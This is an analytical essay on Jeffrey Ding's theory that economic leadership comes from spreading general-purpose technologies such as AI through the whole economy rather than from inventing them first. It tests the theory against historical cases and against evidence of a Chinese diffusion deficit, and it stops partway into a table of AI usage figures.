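# Jeffrey Ding's theory of technology diffusion and the idea of a US–China AI race

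## What does Ding's theory claim, and what does it reject?

Jeffrey Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University who studies how new technologies change the balance of economic power between countries. He argues that a country gains economic leadership by spreading a few technologies with very broad uses, such as electricity, through its whole economy, and that being first to invent them matters much less. Politicians and executives often describe artificial intelligence as a race between the United States and China to build the most capable system. If Ding is right, economic leadership depends instead on a slower contest to put AI to productive use in more farms, hospitals, factories and offices.

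Ding became known through ChinAI, a newsletter he has run since 2018, in which he translates Chinese writing on AI into English. His theory began as his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (2021). His article in a 2024 issue of *International Studies Quarterly* sets out the general argument, and his *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2024) applies it to China. Princeton University Press published the full version in 2024 as *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which won the 2025 Lepgold Book Prize for the best book in international relations.

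The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg had already worked out the idea of a general-purpose technology, or GPT. (The abbreviation is older than OpenAI's GPT models and unrelated to them.) *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (1995) gives a GPT three properties: many industries use it as an input, it has room to keep improving, and its improvement makes research in those industries more productive. The third property means that a better electric motor, besides being useful in itself, gives a maker of lifts or washing machines something new to design around. In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding described diffusion as "the spread of a technology across a population of users". For a GPT, that population is potentially every sector of the economy, which is why he puts AI in a different class from electric vehicles or quantum technology.

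Productivity is output per unit of input. The broadest measure is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Economists usually calculate its growth as

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × labour growth

where α is the share of national income that goes to owners of capital, often about a third. If output and capital both grow 3% a year and labour grows 1%, TFP grows by 3 − 1 − 0.67, or about 1.3%. Small differences compound. An economy that grows one percentage point faster than its rival for forty years ends up nearly half as large again relative to that rival. Ding's subject is the economic power transition, a period in which one great power sustains much faster productivity growth than the others and overtakes them.

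### The older account

Most scholars of great powers have looked for the cause of such transitions in leading sectors, which are new, fast-growing industries based on a recent invention, such as cotton textiles around 1780 or synthetic dyes around 1880. The economic historian W. W. Rostow argued around 1960 that growth in any period depends on rapid expansion in a few of these industries, which help others grow by buying from them and selling to them. In 1966 the economist Raymond Vernon added an account of timing, known as the product cycle. Firms first make a new product in the country where they developed it and export it, earning exceptional profits. Then the design becomes standard, foreign firms learn to make the product, and production moves to wherever costs are lowest.

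Robert Gilpin applied this reasoning to world politics. In his account, a dominant power depends on its technological lead and declines once its techniques reach its rivals. In the 1990s, George Modelski and William Thompson matched the rise of successive world powers to bursts of innovation in leading sectors, starting with Song-dynasty China. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who describes the historical route to dominance as "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

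Gilpin's theory also includes diffusion, but he describes it as spreading technology between countries and eroding the leader's advantage. Ding looks at diffusion within a country and treats it as the source of the advantage. He compared the two theories in a 2024 podcast interview with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank.

| | Leading-sector theory | GPT diffusion theory |
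|---|---|---|
| When the growth comes | Early, before rivals catch up | Late, after about four decades |
| Where the advantage lies | In inventing new products and exporting them | In adopting the technology across existing businesses |
| How many industries gain | A few new ones | Most of the economy |

The number of industries that use a technology matters because an industry's productivity growth adds to national growth roughly in proportion to its share of the economy. If a new industry accounts for 2% of output and raises its productivity by 10% a year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to national productivity growth. A technology that raises productivity by only 0.5% a year, but in industries that make up 80% of output, would add 0.4 points.

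A defender of the older theory can answer that leading sectors also benefit the industries they buy from and sell to, as Rostow argued. In the review roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen likewise doubt that the diffusion argument is wholly new. They trace it to the economist Albert Hirschman, who favoured investment in industries with strong links to the rest of the economy. The two theories are therefore more similar than the table suggests. Their predictions clearly differ only when a country leads the new industries but spreads the underlying technology poorly, or the reverse.

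### Why a GPT pays off late

Electricity is the standard example of the delay. The electrical generator dates from 1871, but widespread electrification of American industry came decades later, according to Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review of Ding's book for the International Monetary Fund's magazine. Other people spent much of the intervening time on further inventions. Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) recount in *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology* that the first big uses were street lighting and street railways. Better power generation, refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and washing machines followed, and these later inventions brought most of the productivity growth.

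In 1990, the economic historian Paul David described why factories were slow to benefit from electric motors. Owners gained little when they replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts that carried power to the machines. They gained much more by putting a small motor on each machine, because they could then arrange the floor to suit the work, but this often meant waiting for a new building.

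Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model describes this history as a loop. An improvement in the GPT makes it worthwhile for other industries to invent new uses. These enlarge the market for the GPT, and the larger market funds the next improvement. Most inventions only once raise what an economy can produce, after which returns diminish, while a GPT can raise it again with every turn of the loop. But each turn takes time because it requires designs, equipment and trained people. Computers followed the same course. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the American productivity boom came in the 1990s.

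Ding generalises his figure of about four decades from a handful of technologies, and nothing in the loop determines how long diffusion takes. A general-purpose technology that runs on equipment people already own might spread faster than one that needs new factories. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could also be an exception because it might drive its own diffusion by replacing workers.

### Why wide engineering skill is the bottleneck

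A country can import the basic knowledge behind a GPT through papers, machines and migrating experts. But adapting the technology to a particular brewery, shipyard or insurance office takes someone who understands both the technology and the business. Each industry has to adapt it differently, so the country needs large numbers of these people, though most of them don't have to be brilliant.

Ding calls the schools, training systems and technical associations that widen this pool of engineers "GPT skill infrastructure". The associations help turn scattered know-how into common methods, so that engineers can use what they learn in one industry in the next. Someone who holds the leading-sector view would focus instead on elite laboratories, star scientists and close ties between researchers and the firms in one key industry.

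Wei and Solingen object that Ding never specifies which arrangements make for good skill infrastructure, so a reader may end up inferring its quality from the fact that the technology spread. Ding concedes the first point in the roundtable, but says the function of these arrangements stayed constant. Mechanics' institutes with evening lectures broadened and systematised engineering knowledge in the First Industrial Revolution, and university degrees in computer science did so in the Third. His answer is reasonable, but it does not remove the danger of circular reasoning. To avoid it, an analyst has to count the engineers, courses or graduates in each country before looking at which one pulled ahead.

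### Having a technology and using it

A country can adopt a technology early and still make little use of it, so the date of first use is a poor guide to what its ordinary firms are doing. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri separate the adoption lag, which is the time between an invention and its first use in a country, from the intensity of use, which is how much the country goes on to use it. They found that over two centuries the lags of poor countries moved closer to those of rich countries, while the gap in intensity widened.

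Ding uses steelmaking to show that the first country to introduce a technology may not be the one that adopts it most widely. In the older process, workers poured molten steel into separate moulds, let it set into ingots, and later reheated the ingots to roll them into shape. Continuous casting runs the steel through a cooled, open-ended mould to form one long solid strand, which saves fuel and metal. The Soviet Union began casting steel this way in the mid-1950s, about five years before Japan. By 1980, however, continuous casting accounted for 59% of Japanese steel and only 10.7% of Soviet steel.

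Continuous casting served a single industry and was not a GPT, so the comparison cannot test Ding's theory of economic leadership. It does show that a country's innovation capacity (its ability to produce advances that are new to the world) can far exceed its diffusion capacity (its ability to spread advances through its own economy, wherever they came from). Ding calls this gap a diffusion deficit when it occurs in a rising power, and he argues that China has one.

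### Where Ding stops

Ding's theory is about sustained economic growth, a narrower subject than the phrase "rise and fall of great powers" might suggest. In February 2023 he told the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, that his argument had less bearing on other ways in which science and technology bring a state influence (Ding 2023). He accepted that for some of these, such as prestige, it may be right to ask first who innovates. The theory also does not cover control of supply chains or the most advanced weapons. That September he put the same kind of limit on his AI testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee (Ding 2023).

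Rob Atkinson, the president of ITIF, objected that a country might have the most productive insurers and rubbish collectors in the world and still lose a war because it could not make drones and missiles. Ding agreed that nobody should give up on leading-sector innovation, but he doubted that a single super-weapon would be AI's main contribution to military power. Electricity's military value lay in communications, transport, coastal defence and supply, rather than in the battlefield-sweeping rays that late-nineteenth-century writers had expected.

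Electricity is a fair precedent for a general-purpose technology, but nuclear weapons were a narrow invention that changed the military balance even though very few countries had them. Anyone who expects the most capable AI systems to matter mainly as weapons, or as a way to cut off other countries, can accept everything Ding says about growth and still care a great deal about who builds them first.

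### Can anyone recognise a GPT in advance?

Drezner, reviewing the book in the 2025 roundtable, agrees that scholars have paid too much attention to leading sectors but objects that the theory is useful only in retrospect. Unless an analyst can tell beforehand which technologies will prove general-purpose, he writes, the contrast with leading sectors is "a distinction without a difference". If green energy spreads more widely than AI, for example, a country would probably need different institutions to diffuse it. Because general-purpose technologies take a long time to pay off, the country would have to start building those institutions well before the results were known.

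Ding replies that forecasts need not be perfect to be useful, and he points to a measure by the economist Sergio Petralia. In *Mapping General Purpose Technologies with Patent Data*, Petralia (2020) estimates the three defining properties of a GPT. He uses the growth rate of a technology's patents to estimate its room to improve. He estimates how widely industries use it by having a program search all available patents for its characteristic vocabulary. He estimates how well it combines with other technologies by counting how often claims to both occur in the same patent. Petralia tried the measure on early twentieth-century electrical technology and on computers and communications, both of which economists already regarded as GPTs. The results show that the measure can identify a known GPT, but not how often it would mistake a new technology for one.

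Goldfarb and colleagues see this as an advance because most earlier methods depended on citations from later patents, which take about a decade to build up. They also note that patents record invention, not adoption. This weakness is a particular problem for Ding, whose central argument is that people pay too much attention to invention.

Their own method comes closer to what he needs. They took about 202 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to October 2019 and looked for 21 emerging technologies among the skills employers asked for. They ranked the technologies by how evenly the advertisements were spread across industries, how many and what share were for research jobs, and how evenly those research jobs were spread. Machine learning and a group of related data technologies ranked at or near the top on every measure, and most of the others did not look likely to become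 GPTs. The job measures also helped predict how a technology would score five years later on patent measures modelled on Petralia's.

This is decent evidence against the strong form of Drezner's objection. The advertisements stop three years before the release of ChatGPT, and machine learning already stood out in them as a likely GPT. But Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that they can only rank candidates against one another. They have no threshold above which a technology counts as a GPT, and no agreed list of true GPTs to check the ranking against. They may also have assessed some technologies too early, such as quantum computing. A government could reasonably use the ranking to favour machine learning over most of the other 20 technologies, but not to predict how large the benefits will be or whether they will arrive in ten years or forty.

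## Do the industrial revolutions support the theory?

Ding's main evidence comes from three historical periods in which important new technologies appeared and one great power challenged another. For each, he asks whether the growth that decided the contest came early from a few new industries or late from most of the economy. Scholars had usually read all three periods as support for leading-sector theory, so the theory should do well in them. Ding also considers two other explanations: that foreign threats spur a state to develop technology, and that some varieties of capitalism suit new technology better than others.

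In ECIPE's *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, Ding asks, if technology drove Britain's rise, how did it do so? He therefore assumes in his cases that technology mattered. He begins with the First Industrial Revolution because he thinks technology did much less to decide earlier contests, such as those involving Portugal and the Dutch.

| Period | Leading sector, and who led it | GPT that Ding credits | Who held the productivity lead at the end |
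|---|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | Cotton textiles, Britain | Iron machinery | Britain |
| 1870–1914 | Synthetic dyes, Germany | Interchangeable manufacturing | United States |
| 1960–2000 | Consumer electronics, Japan | Computers | United States |

Britain led in both cotton and iron machinery, so both theories predict the right winner for 1780–1840, and only the timing and breadth of growth can distinguish between them. The theories predict different winners for the two later periods.

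### How the United States overtook Britain

The United States passed Britain in total factor productivity but Germany never did, as Ding told ECIPE, even though Germany before 1914 looked like a model of leading-sector success. German firms made over 85% of the world's synthetic dyes in 1913, in the most scientific industry of the time, and the best American chemistry students went to German universities for their doctorates.

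Ding's explanation is interchangeable manufacturing. Around 1800 a gunsmith filed each part of a musket's lock until it fitted its neighbours, so a part from one gun rarely fitted another. American armouries learned to cut the parts on specialised machine tools and check them against gauges, until any part would fit any gun of the same model. Assembly and repair then took much less skill. The method could spread to other industries because drilling, milling and turning metal are much the same in every trade. Ding draws on the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, who described how toolmakers solved a problem for one customer and sold the solution to the next, so that techniques spread from making guns to making sewing machines and then bicycles.

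By 1907 machine intensity, roughly the amount of machinery used per worker, was more than twice as high in the United States as in Britain or Germany. American engineering training also expanded. In 1862 Congress granted the states federal land to fund colleges of agriculture and engineering, and the number of engineering schools rose from 6 that year to 126 in 1917. Ding told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on Chinese technology and policy, that these land-grant colleges built up practical mechanical engineering across the country, well beyond the elite universities.

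The growth was also broad. Industries based on "great inventions" such as electricity, chemicals and the internal combustion engine produced only 29% of American TFP growth between 1899 and 1909. This counts against the idea that a few new industries produced most of the growth. But these industries were a modest part of the economy, so their share of TFP growth may still have been well above their share of output. The decade also comes near the end of the period, when much of the catching up had already happened.

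Electricity is a general-purpose technology (GPT), but it came too late to explain why the United States overtook Britain. If a GPT takes about four decades to raise productivity across the economy, the generator of 1871 should have done so from about 1911, when the United States was already ahead.

Ding uses chemistry to argue that a country can benefit from the science behind a leading sector without dominating the sector itself. German firms excelled at discovering new dyes, while American universities, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed chemical engineering, which treats production as a series of common steps such as crystallising, distilling and filtering. An engineer who understands crystallisation can work in a sugar refinery as well as in a dye works, and the methods spread to food preservation and petroleum. As with electricity, though, the timing makes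 it hard to use chemical engineering to explain how the United States overtook Britain. MIT began teaching it in 1888, and the idea of common steps got its name, "unit operations", only in 1915.

Ding's case therefore depends mostly on interchangeable manufacturing, and its timing raises another problem. In 1998 the economic historian Stephen Broadberry compared output per worker in Britain, Germany and the United States sector by sector. He found that American manufacturing was already about twice as productive as British manufacturing around 1870, and that the ratio changed little afterwards. The United States pulled ahead overall mainly because workers left its farms for more productive jobs and because its services improved. On these figures, better factory methods explain why American factories were ahead, but not why the whole economy overtook Britain when it did. Ding could reply that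 the same methods produced reapers for farms and typewriters for offices, which is the sort of spread his theory predicts. To make that reply convincing, someone would have to measure how much of the gain on farms and in offices came from such machines.

An older explanation, which the historian H. J. Habakkuk argued for in 1962, is that American manufacturers mechanised because labour was scarce and expensive. If so, engineering schools may have multiplied partly because manufacturers already wanted engineers. The count of 126 schools comes from 1917, after the United States had taken the lead, so it does not show whether the schools or the demand for engineers came first.

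### Britain's machines and its cotton

Ding attributes Britain's rise more to the spread of iron machinery into many trades than to cotton, which is central to the familiar account. Cotton grew very rapidly from the 1780s and became a major export industry, while iron machinery spread more slowly. Ding traces Britain's advantage much more to its large supply of competent mechanics than to famous inventors such as James Watt. Associations brought these mechanics together with scientists and entrepreneurs.

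A database of 759 British mechanics and engineers, compiled by the economists Ralf Meisenzahl and Joel Mokyr, gives this claim some support. It covers people who improved and applied machines, including many whom popular histories leave out. Many of those listed had trained as apprentices. But the database covers only Britain, so it cannot show that France or the Netherlands had fewer such people. Ding needs that comparison because he says Britain surpassed those two rivals.

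Historians also disagree about how broad British growth was. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley found rapid productivity growth in a few industries, notably cotton, and slow change in most others. In 1997 Peter Temin objected that Britain also exported many other kinds of manufactured goods, which it could hardly have done if only a few industries had improved. Ding's account depends on something close to Temin's view. If Crafts and Harley are right, leading-sector theory fits the British case better than Ding allows.

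Coal is the best-known rival explanation. Britain had plenty of it, and iron-making and steam engines needed a great deal. Ding answers in ECIPE that the Dutch already had cheap access to coal by the time iron machinery took off, yet did not adopt it as widely as Britain did. This is a good reason to think that coal was not enough by itself, but it does not show that Britain could have managed without coal.

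### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

In the 1980s many Americans expected Japan to become the world's leading economy. Its firms had won large shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, warned that this economic strength would eventually become military power. A poll late in the decade found more Americans worried about Japan than about the Soviet threat. Ding told ChinaTalk that Japan reached about 90% of the American level of TFP and then stalled. Its TFP growth fell from 2.4% a year in 1983–91 to 0.2% a year in the 1990s.

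Ding argues that Japan fell behind in adopting computers because it trained too few software engineers. It set up centres of excellence at certain universities but did not build a wide range of institutions below them. American universities were less centralised and could add computer science courses more easily, and the United States also drew on immigrants who came to study and work in the field.

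Wei and Solingen consider Japan the most useful of the cases. Japan dominated new industries without spreading the underlying technology well, and it did not overtake the United States. If countries that dominate new industries usually spread the technology well too, as a sceptic could suppose, the two theories would be hard to tell apart.

The size of the slump is harder for Ding to explain. Japan's productivity grew quickly in the 1980s without widespread use of computers. Slow computerisation can therefore explain why Japan missed the American boom of the late 1990s, but it does not obviously explain why Japan's own growth almost stopped. One reason may be that a country at 90% of the leader's level has little left to copy. Another is surely the collapse of Japanese share and property prices around 1990, after which banks kept lending to firms that could not repay. Ding accepts that fiscal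 and monetary policy also contributed.

David Kang, a specialist in East Asian politics, raises a different objection in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues. He argues that Japan was never likely to catch up, for reasons unrelated to computers. If he is right, Japan's failure is weak evidence against leading-sector theory.

Kang's first reason is population. He says the United States had 350 million people in the 1990s and Japan had 130 million, so Japan would have needed three times the American output per person to match the American economy. But the United States had only about 250 million people in 1990. Japan had about half as many, as Ding says, and would have needed twice the American output per person, which was still far out of reach.

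Ding replies that he is explaining productivity among great powers, which he defines by both economic size and efficiency. He cites the political scientist Michael Beckley, who multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person. By this measure, if China equalled American output with four times the population, it would score only a quarter as much as the United States. The reasoning is that a populous state must spend more of its output on welfare and domestic security. Japan, by contrast, reached about 85% of American GDP per person and 71% of American GDP in the early 1990s, which Ding takes as proof that its challenge was real.

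These two percentages must use different measures, because a country with half the population and 85% of the output per person has only about 42% of the total output. The 71% figure uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was exceptionally strong, which makes Japan's economy look much closer in size to America's than it was. Kang is therefore right that Japan was too small to match the American economy. But a small country can be as efficient as a large one, so population does not explain why Japan's productivity stopped gaining on America's.

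Kang's second reason, politics and culture, could explain the stall. He describes a complacent country in which one party stayed in power and even Shinzo Abe, its most dynamic prime minister in a generation, could not push through economic reform. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3% a year it would have reached about $11 trillion in 2010 dollars, instead of $6.2 trillion. But much of Kang's evidence comes from after the stall began. For example, the number of Japanese students in the United States fell from 46,497 in 2000 to 13,959 in 2023, a decline that may be as much a result of stagnation as a cause.

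Kang thinks China's prospects are much better than Japan's were. With four times the American population, China can match the size of the American economy at a quarter of the output per person. He also cites Ding's own book, which attributes 78% of Chinese growth between 1978 and 2007 to rising total factor productivity (TFP). If China has been getting more efficient, not just adding workers and machines, it may have further to rise.

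Ding answers that China is further behind the United States than Japan was at its peak, because China's GDP is around 65% of America's and the gap in efficiency is wider. The 65% again depends on exchange rates. After adjustment for lower Chinese prices, China's economy has been larger than America's since the mid-2010s, so Kang has the better argument on size, though Ding has the better one on efficiency. The 78% figure does not much change the conclusion about efficiency, because TFP also rises when a farm worker moves to a more productive job in a factory. China cannot keep moving workers this way indefinitely, and these moves need not involve any technology that is new to the factory.

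### Software skills in a larger group of countries

In one chapter of the book, Ding looks beyond the great powers. He uses a broad international sample to test statistically whether countries with more widespread training in software engineering also adopted computers more. Wei and Solingen see this as a check on whether the pattern in his historical cases holds more generally.

Comparing software training and computer use across countries is a sensible response to the small number of cases, but it tests only part of the argument. A strong relationship between the two would support the claim that skills help a general-purpose technology spread. It would not show that this spread makes one great power overtake another, which happens too rarely to test with this kind of statistics. The relationship could also have other explanations, since rich countries can afford more computer science courses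 and more computers, and a country that buys many computers will want more programmers. The result is most informative if, among countries with similar incomes, training became more widespread before computer use did.

### Three cases and many possible causes

The United States came out ahead in both cases that distinguish between the theories, which makes it hard to separate the effect of diffusion from other American advantages. In both periods the country had a very large home market, rich natural resources and many immigrants, and any of these could have raised productivity. The United States also had more engineers, but comparing it with Germany and Japan is not enough to determine how much of its lead was due to those engineers.

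The two rival explanations Ding considers fit the evidence less well. Germany faced more pressing foreign threats before 1914 than the United States did, so a theory based on such threats does not readily explain the American lead. A theory based on varieties of capitalism does not easily explain why the United States overtook Britain, since both had liberal market economies.

The result also depends on which technologies count as GPTs. Ding leaves out railways and cars, although the economists Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar include both. Cars make little difference before 1914, since Ford introduced its moving assembly line only in 1913. Railways matter more because they joined the American states into a single market, which made it worthwhile to produce standard goods in huge numbers. If railways were a GPT, the American case would still be about diffusion, but capital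 and land would help explain it alongside engineers, which would weaken Ding's claim about skills.

Defenders of leading-sector theory can also choose steel and software as the leading sectors. The United States became the largest steel producer before 1900, and its firms led the world in microprocessors and packaged software in the 1990s, so the theory then predicts the right winner both times. But choosing industries after seeing who won does not test a theory, and the same is true of choosing general-purpose technologies that way.

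### Where do good institutions come from?

Wei and Solingen object that Ding infers good institutions from good outcomes. The objection is weakest for the United States, where engineering schools can at least be counted. It is stronger for Britain, because most mechanics' institutes opened in the 1820s or later, when machinery had been spreading for decades. For the earlier years, Ding has to rely on apprenticeships and informal lectures. The objection is strongest for Japan, which had plenty of engineers in the 1980s and schools that many foreigners admired. Ding's argument requires that these were the wrong kind of engineers for computers, and it would be stronger if someone had measured the shortage of the right kind before the slump began. Wei and Solingen suggest looking at how an education system reforms courses, keeps good instructors and coordinates universities with industry.

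Drezner objects that the theory is "devoid of politics". New technology creates losers as well as winners, and the losers may be able to block it. When ChinaTalk asked about resistance to new methods, Ding agreed that it slows diffusion, but said that vested interests are hard to measure and that all advanced economies probably have some. He prefers factors that he can compare across industries, such as the supply of engineers. That is a practical reason to study skills first, but countries may still have differed more in their politics than in their training.

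In reply to Drezner, Ding suggests why governments may neglect diffusion. A policy to support one leading industry has a few obvious winners who will campaign for it, while the benefits of wider engineering education are spread thinly across the economy. He also suggests that decentralised systems may respond better to new demands for skills. American universities fit that idea better than German ones, which were run by separate states in the nineteenth century yet became famous for advanced research. Ding regards these as questions for later work and says his contribution is to show which institutions need explaining.

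The history of the land-grant colleges supports Drezner. President James Buchanan vetoed the first bill to create them in 1859. Congress passed a new one in 1862, after most Southern members, a main source of opposition, had left to join the Confederacy. Ding credits these colleges with America's rise, but their creation depended on secession, which his theory does not cover.

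## Does China have a diffusion deficit?

Ding's historical example of a diffusion deficit is the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, trained about twice as many science PhDs as the United States, and by 1970 led the world in the share of national product it spent on research and development (R&D). Many Western observers expected it to become a technological giant. In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding cites a comparison across nine fields in which the Soviet Union ranked first at pioneering innovations and last at adopting them. The CIA concluded in 1969 that no major Soviet industry used technology as good, on average, as its American or Western European counterpart. By the 1970s Soviet productivity growth was slowing.

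Trachtenberg (2014), in *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance during the Cold War*, asks whether Western experts should have foreseen the Soviet collapse. The CIA's assessment shows that some of them had noticed the weakness, at least in technology. This helps Ding's case, because it means the right evidence was available at the time but people paid more attention to research spending.

The Soviet Union's experience is less useful for explaining why China might have a deficit. Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they could lose money by stopping a production line to install better equipment. Most Chinese firms will lose customers to competitors if they fall behind. To explain a possible deficit in China, Ding therefore looks instead at skills, links between universities and industry, and government controls on information.

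### How Ding measured China

Ding started with the Global Innovation Index, in which the UN's World Intellectual Property Organization ranks about 130 economies on dozens of indicators. He sorted the relevant indicators into two groups. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the R&D spending of its top three firms. The diffusion group includes the strength of links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's world ranks on the indicators in each group. Ding (2023) gave the results for 2020 to Congress's US–China commission in *China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*.

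| Average world rank, 2020 | Innovation | Diffusion | Gap in places |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 | 33.4 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 | 15.0 |

The two countries rank almost level on innovation, but China ranks about 20 places lower on diffusion. Ding also checked the pattern against data for 2014 and 2017 and against the World Economic Forum's Global Competitiveness Index. These checks make it unlikely that 2020 was an outlier, but they are not fully independent, because in those years the Global Innovation Index took its measure of university–industry collaboration from the Forum's survey of executives.

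Ding has some evidence that diffusion indicators deserve the extra weight. The economist Jakob Madsen estimated in 2007 that 93% of total factor productivity growth in rich countries came from knowledge developed abroad. In 2011 Michelle Alexopoulos found that R&D intensity and patenting tracked later productivity less well than measures of how actively people spread information about new products and processes.

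### What the ranks can hide

The United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation. Some drop is normal for any leading innovator, because a country near the top of one ranking has more room to fall than to rise on another. Comparing the two countries' drops is therefore more informative, and China's is about 18 places larger.

Ranks also don't show how far apart countries' scores are. If thirty countries have nearly the same score, a tiny difference can move a country thirty places. Averaging ranks can hide a single bad result too. For example, a country that ranks 40th on nine indicators and 110th on a tenth has an average rank of 47.

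A more serious problem is that population size affects the two groups of indicators differently. A country of 1.4 billion people should have better top universities and bigger top firms than a country of 5 million, because it has more of both to choose from. How much technology an ordinary business uses depends more on how rich the country is. So a very large middle-income country would tend to show a diffusion deficit even if it spread technology as well as any other country at its income level.

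Ding could fairly answer that low use of technology holds back productivity whatever its cause, but the cause matters for his forecast. A deficit caused by low income should shrink as China gets richer, while one caused by poor institutions may last. An analyst would have to compare China with countries of similar income, as well as with the United States, to separate the two causes.

Ding points out that in 2018 China spent a smaller share of its GDP on public education than Brazil, Malaysia, Mexico or South Africa, but a far larger share on R&D. This comparison is better evidence of a lopsided policy than the average ranks are, although education spending is a poor measure of what students learn.

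### Cloud computing, small firms and engineers

Ding supplements the ranks with direct evidence on how businesses use digital technology. Cloud computing, which lets firms rent computing power and software over the internet, matters most for AI because most small firms would use it to access a model. In *China's AI Implementation Gap* (2024), Ding reports that over 85% of American firms used the cloud in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate. A 2020 report found that fewer than a tenth of China's small and medium-sized firms had started projects to improve their business with data-based predictions.

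Ding blames government policy for part of the gap. Internet censorship and rules requiring data to stay in China have cut small firms off from foreign cloud services, and large state-owned firms have hesitated to hand their data to outside providers. In April 2023 the government drafted rules that would have made developers of generative AI verify the truth of their training data, which is close to impossible for a model trained on much of the internet. It later relaxed some of these provisions.

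To compare skills, Ding counts the universities with at least one researcher who had published a paper at a leading AI conference. In 2020–21 the United States had 159 and China had 29. He treats this as a minimum standard for training ordinary AI engineers, but conference papers measure research, and a college could teach students to adapt existing models very well without publishing anything. Ding also compares the number of joint papers by academics and company researchers, of which the United States produced more than twice as many as China in 2015–19. This is a closer measure of diffusion because joint papers show knowledge passing between universities and firms.

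The historian Victor Seow has raised the more basic question of what counts as successful uptake. Ding accepts that China spread mobile payments and high-speed rail very quickly, but he treats them as exceptions to a generally slow record. Mobile payments also show how hard it is to choose a measure. Many Chinese shoppers went from cash to phones without owning a credit card, so anyone measuring progress by card use would have reported a failure. Low use of cloud software could be partly misleading in the same way if small firms run their business through messaging apps instead.

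Almost all of this evidence is older than ChatGPT. Ding takes China's rank for general access to and use of digital technology, 83rd in the world and 67 places behind the United States, from a 2017 report. This is reasonable evidence that China had a deficit in the 2010s, but it cannot show whether China still has one.

### Beijing's plan for diffusion

China's leaders have since made the spread of AI an explicit goal. *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (Kong and Li, 2026) traces the "AI Plus" initiative from the government's 2024 work report to the recommendations for its next five-year plan. The recommendations aim to embed AI in every sector and treat it as a general-purpose technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a detailed directive on the initiative, covering science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

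The directive's best-known targets are for the adoption rate of "new-generation intelligent terminals, AI agents and other applications" to reach 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Terminals are devices such as phones, computers and cars, and agents are programs that carry out tasks for a user. The directive does not specify whether the percentages refer to people, households, firms or devices. Neither target measures the share of firms that use AI or the share of the economy that depends on it. Because people replace their phones every few years and manufacturers now build AI into new ones, China could get a long way towards 70% without any factory changing how it works.

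Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard see diffusion as the real aim of Chinese AI strategy. They argue that American talk of an AI race has obscured what the two countries are competing over, as Chen explains in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen, co-author of "China's Diffusion-Forward AI Strategy"*. In their account, local governments and state investment capital play a large role. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that commercial constraints on the industry, as well as Beijing's policy, push Chinese developers towards kinds of progress other than making the most capable model.

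If Chen and Rithmire are right, Ding's description of Beijing as focused on innovation is out of date. He based it largely on the 2017 national AI plan, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. But even if Beijing now wants diffusion, it may be bad at achieving it. Local officials can much more easily subsidise computing centres and order hospitals to install a model than provide a small manufacturer with an engineer who can put one to use.

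Private investors could fill some of that gap by funding start-ups, which often turn a general model into a product for one industry. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, have argued that venture capital for such start-ups is scarce in China. State funds can make up some of the shortfall, but officials who have to account for losses may avoid the small, risky firms that need the money most.

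### Machines that hospitals bought and rarely used well

Early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones, and reports soon described hospitals, local governments and the military adopting it. Ding noticed that few people asked how these organizations were adopting it. They often bought an "all-in-one machine", a server sold with a DeepSeek model already installed. A buyer could keep its data on its own premises and, within days, say that it was using AI.

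The machines had fallen out of favour within about four months. ChinAI's *China's Compute Year in Review*, Ding's translation of a report by the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, gives several reasons. Some machines ran only "distilled" models, smaller and weaker models trained to imitate a large one. Owners had trouble updating the software without buying new hardware. Most vendors wanted quick sales, and many buyers wanted good publicity. Adapting the machine to an organisation's work took skilled staff, and many companies gave up when they found they had none.

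As Ding's theory predicts, the technology arrived quickly, but a shortage of ordinary engineering skill limited what people did with it. A survey would give the wrong impression here, because a hospital with an idle machine could truthfully report that it had adopted AI. However, one failed product does not show that Chinese organisations in general use AI badly. Some of the buyers may have switched to cloud services, which would be an improvement.

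### Who uses AI, and how much?

Individuals in China have taken up generative AI very quickly. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the country's main survey of internet use, counted 249 million users in December 2024 and 602 million a year later. For the United States, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes the results of a survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. American figures on work come from the polling company Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and from a Census Bureau survey of businesses, reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

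| Source | Group | Date | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNIC | Whole Chinese population | December 2025 | Having used generative AI | 42.8% |
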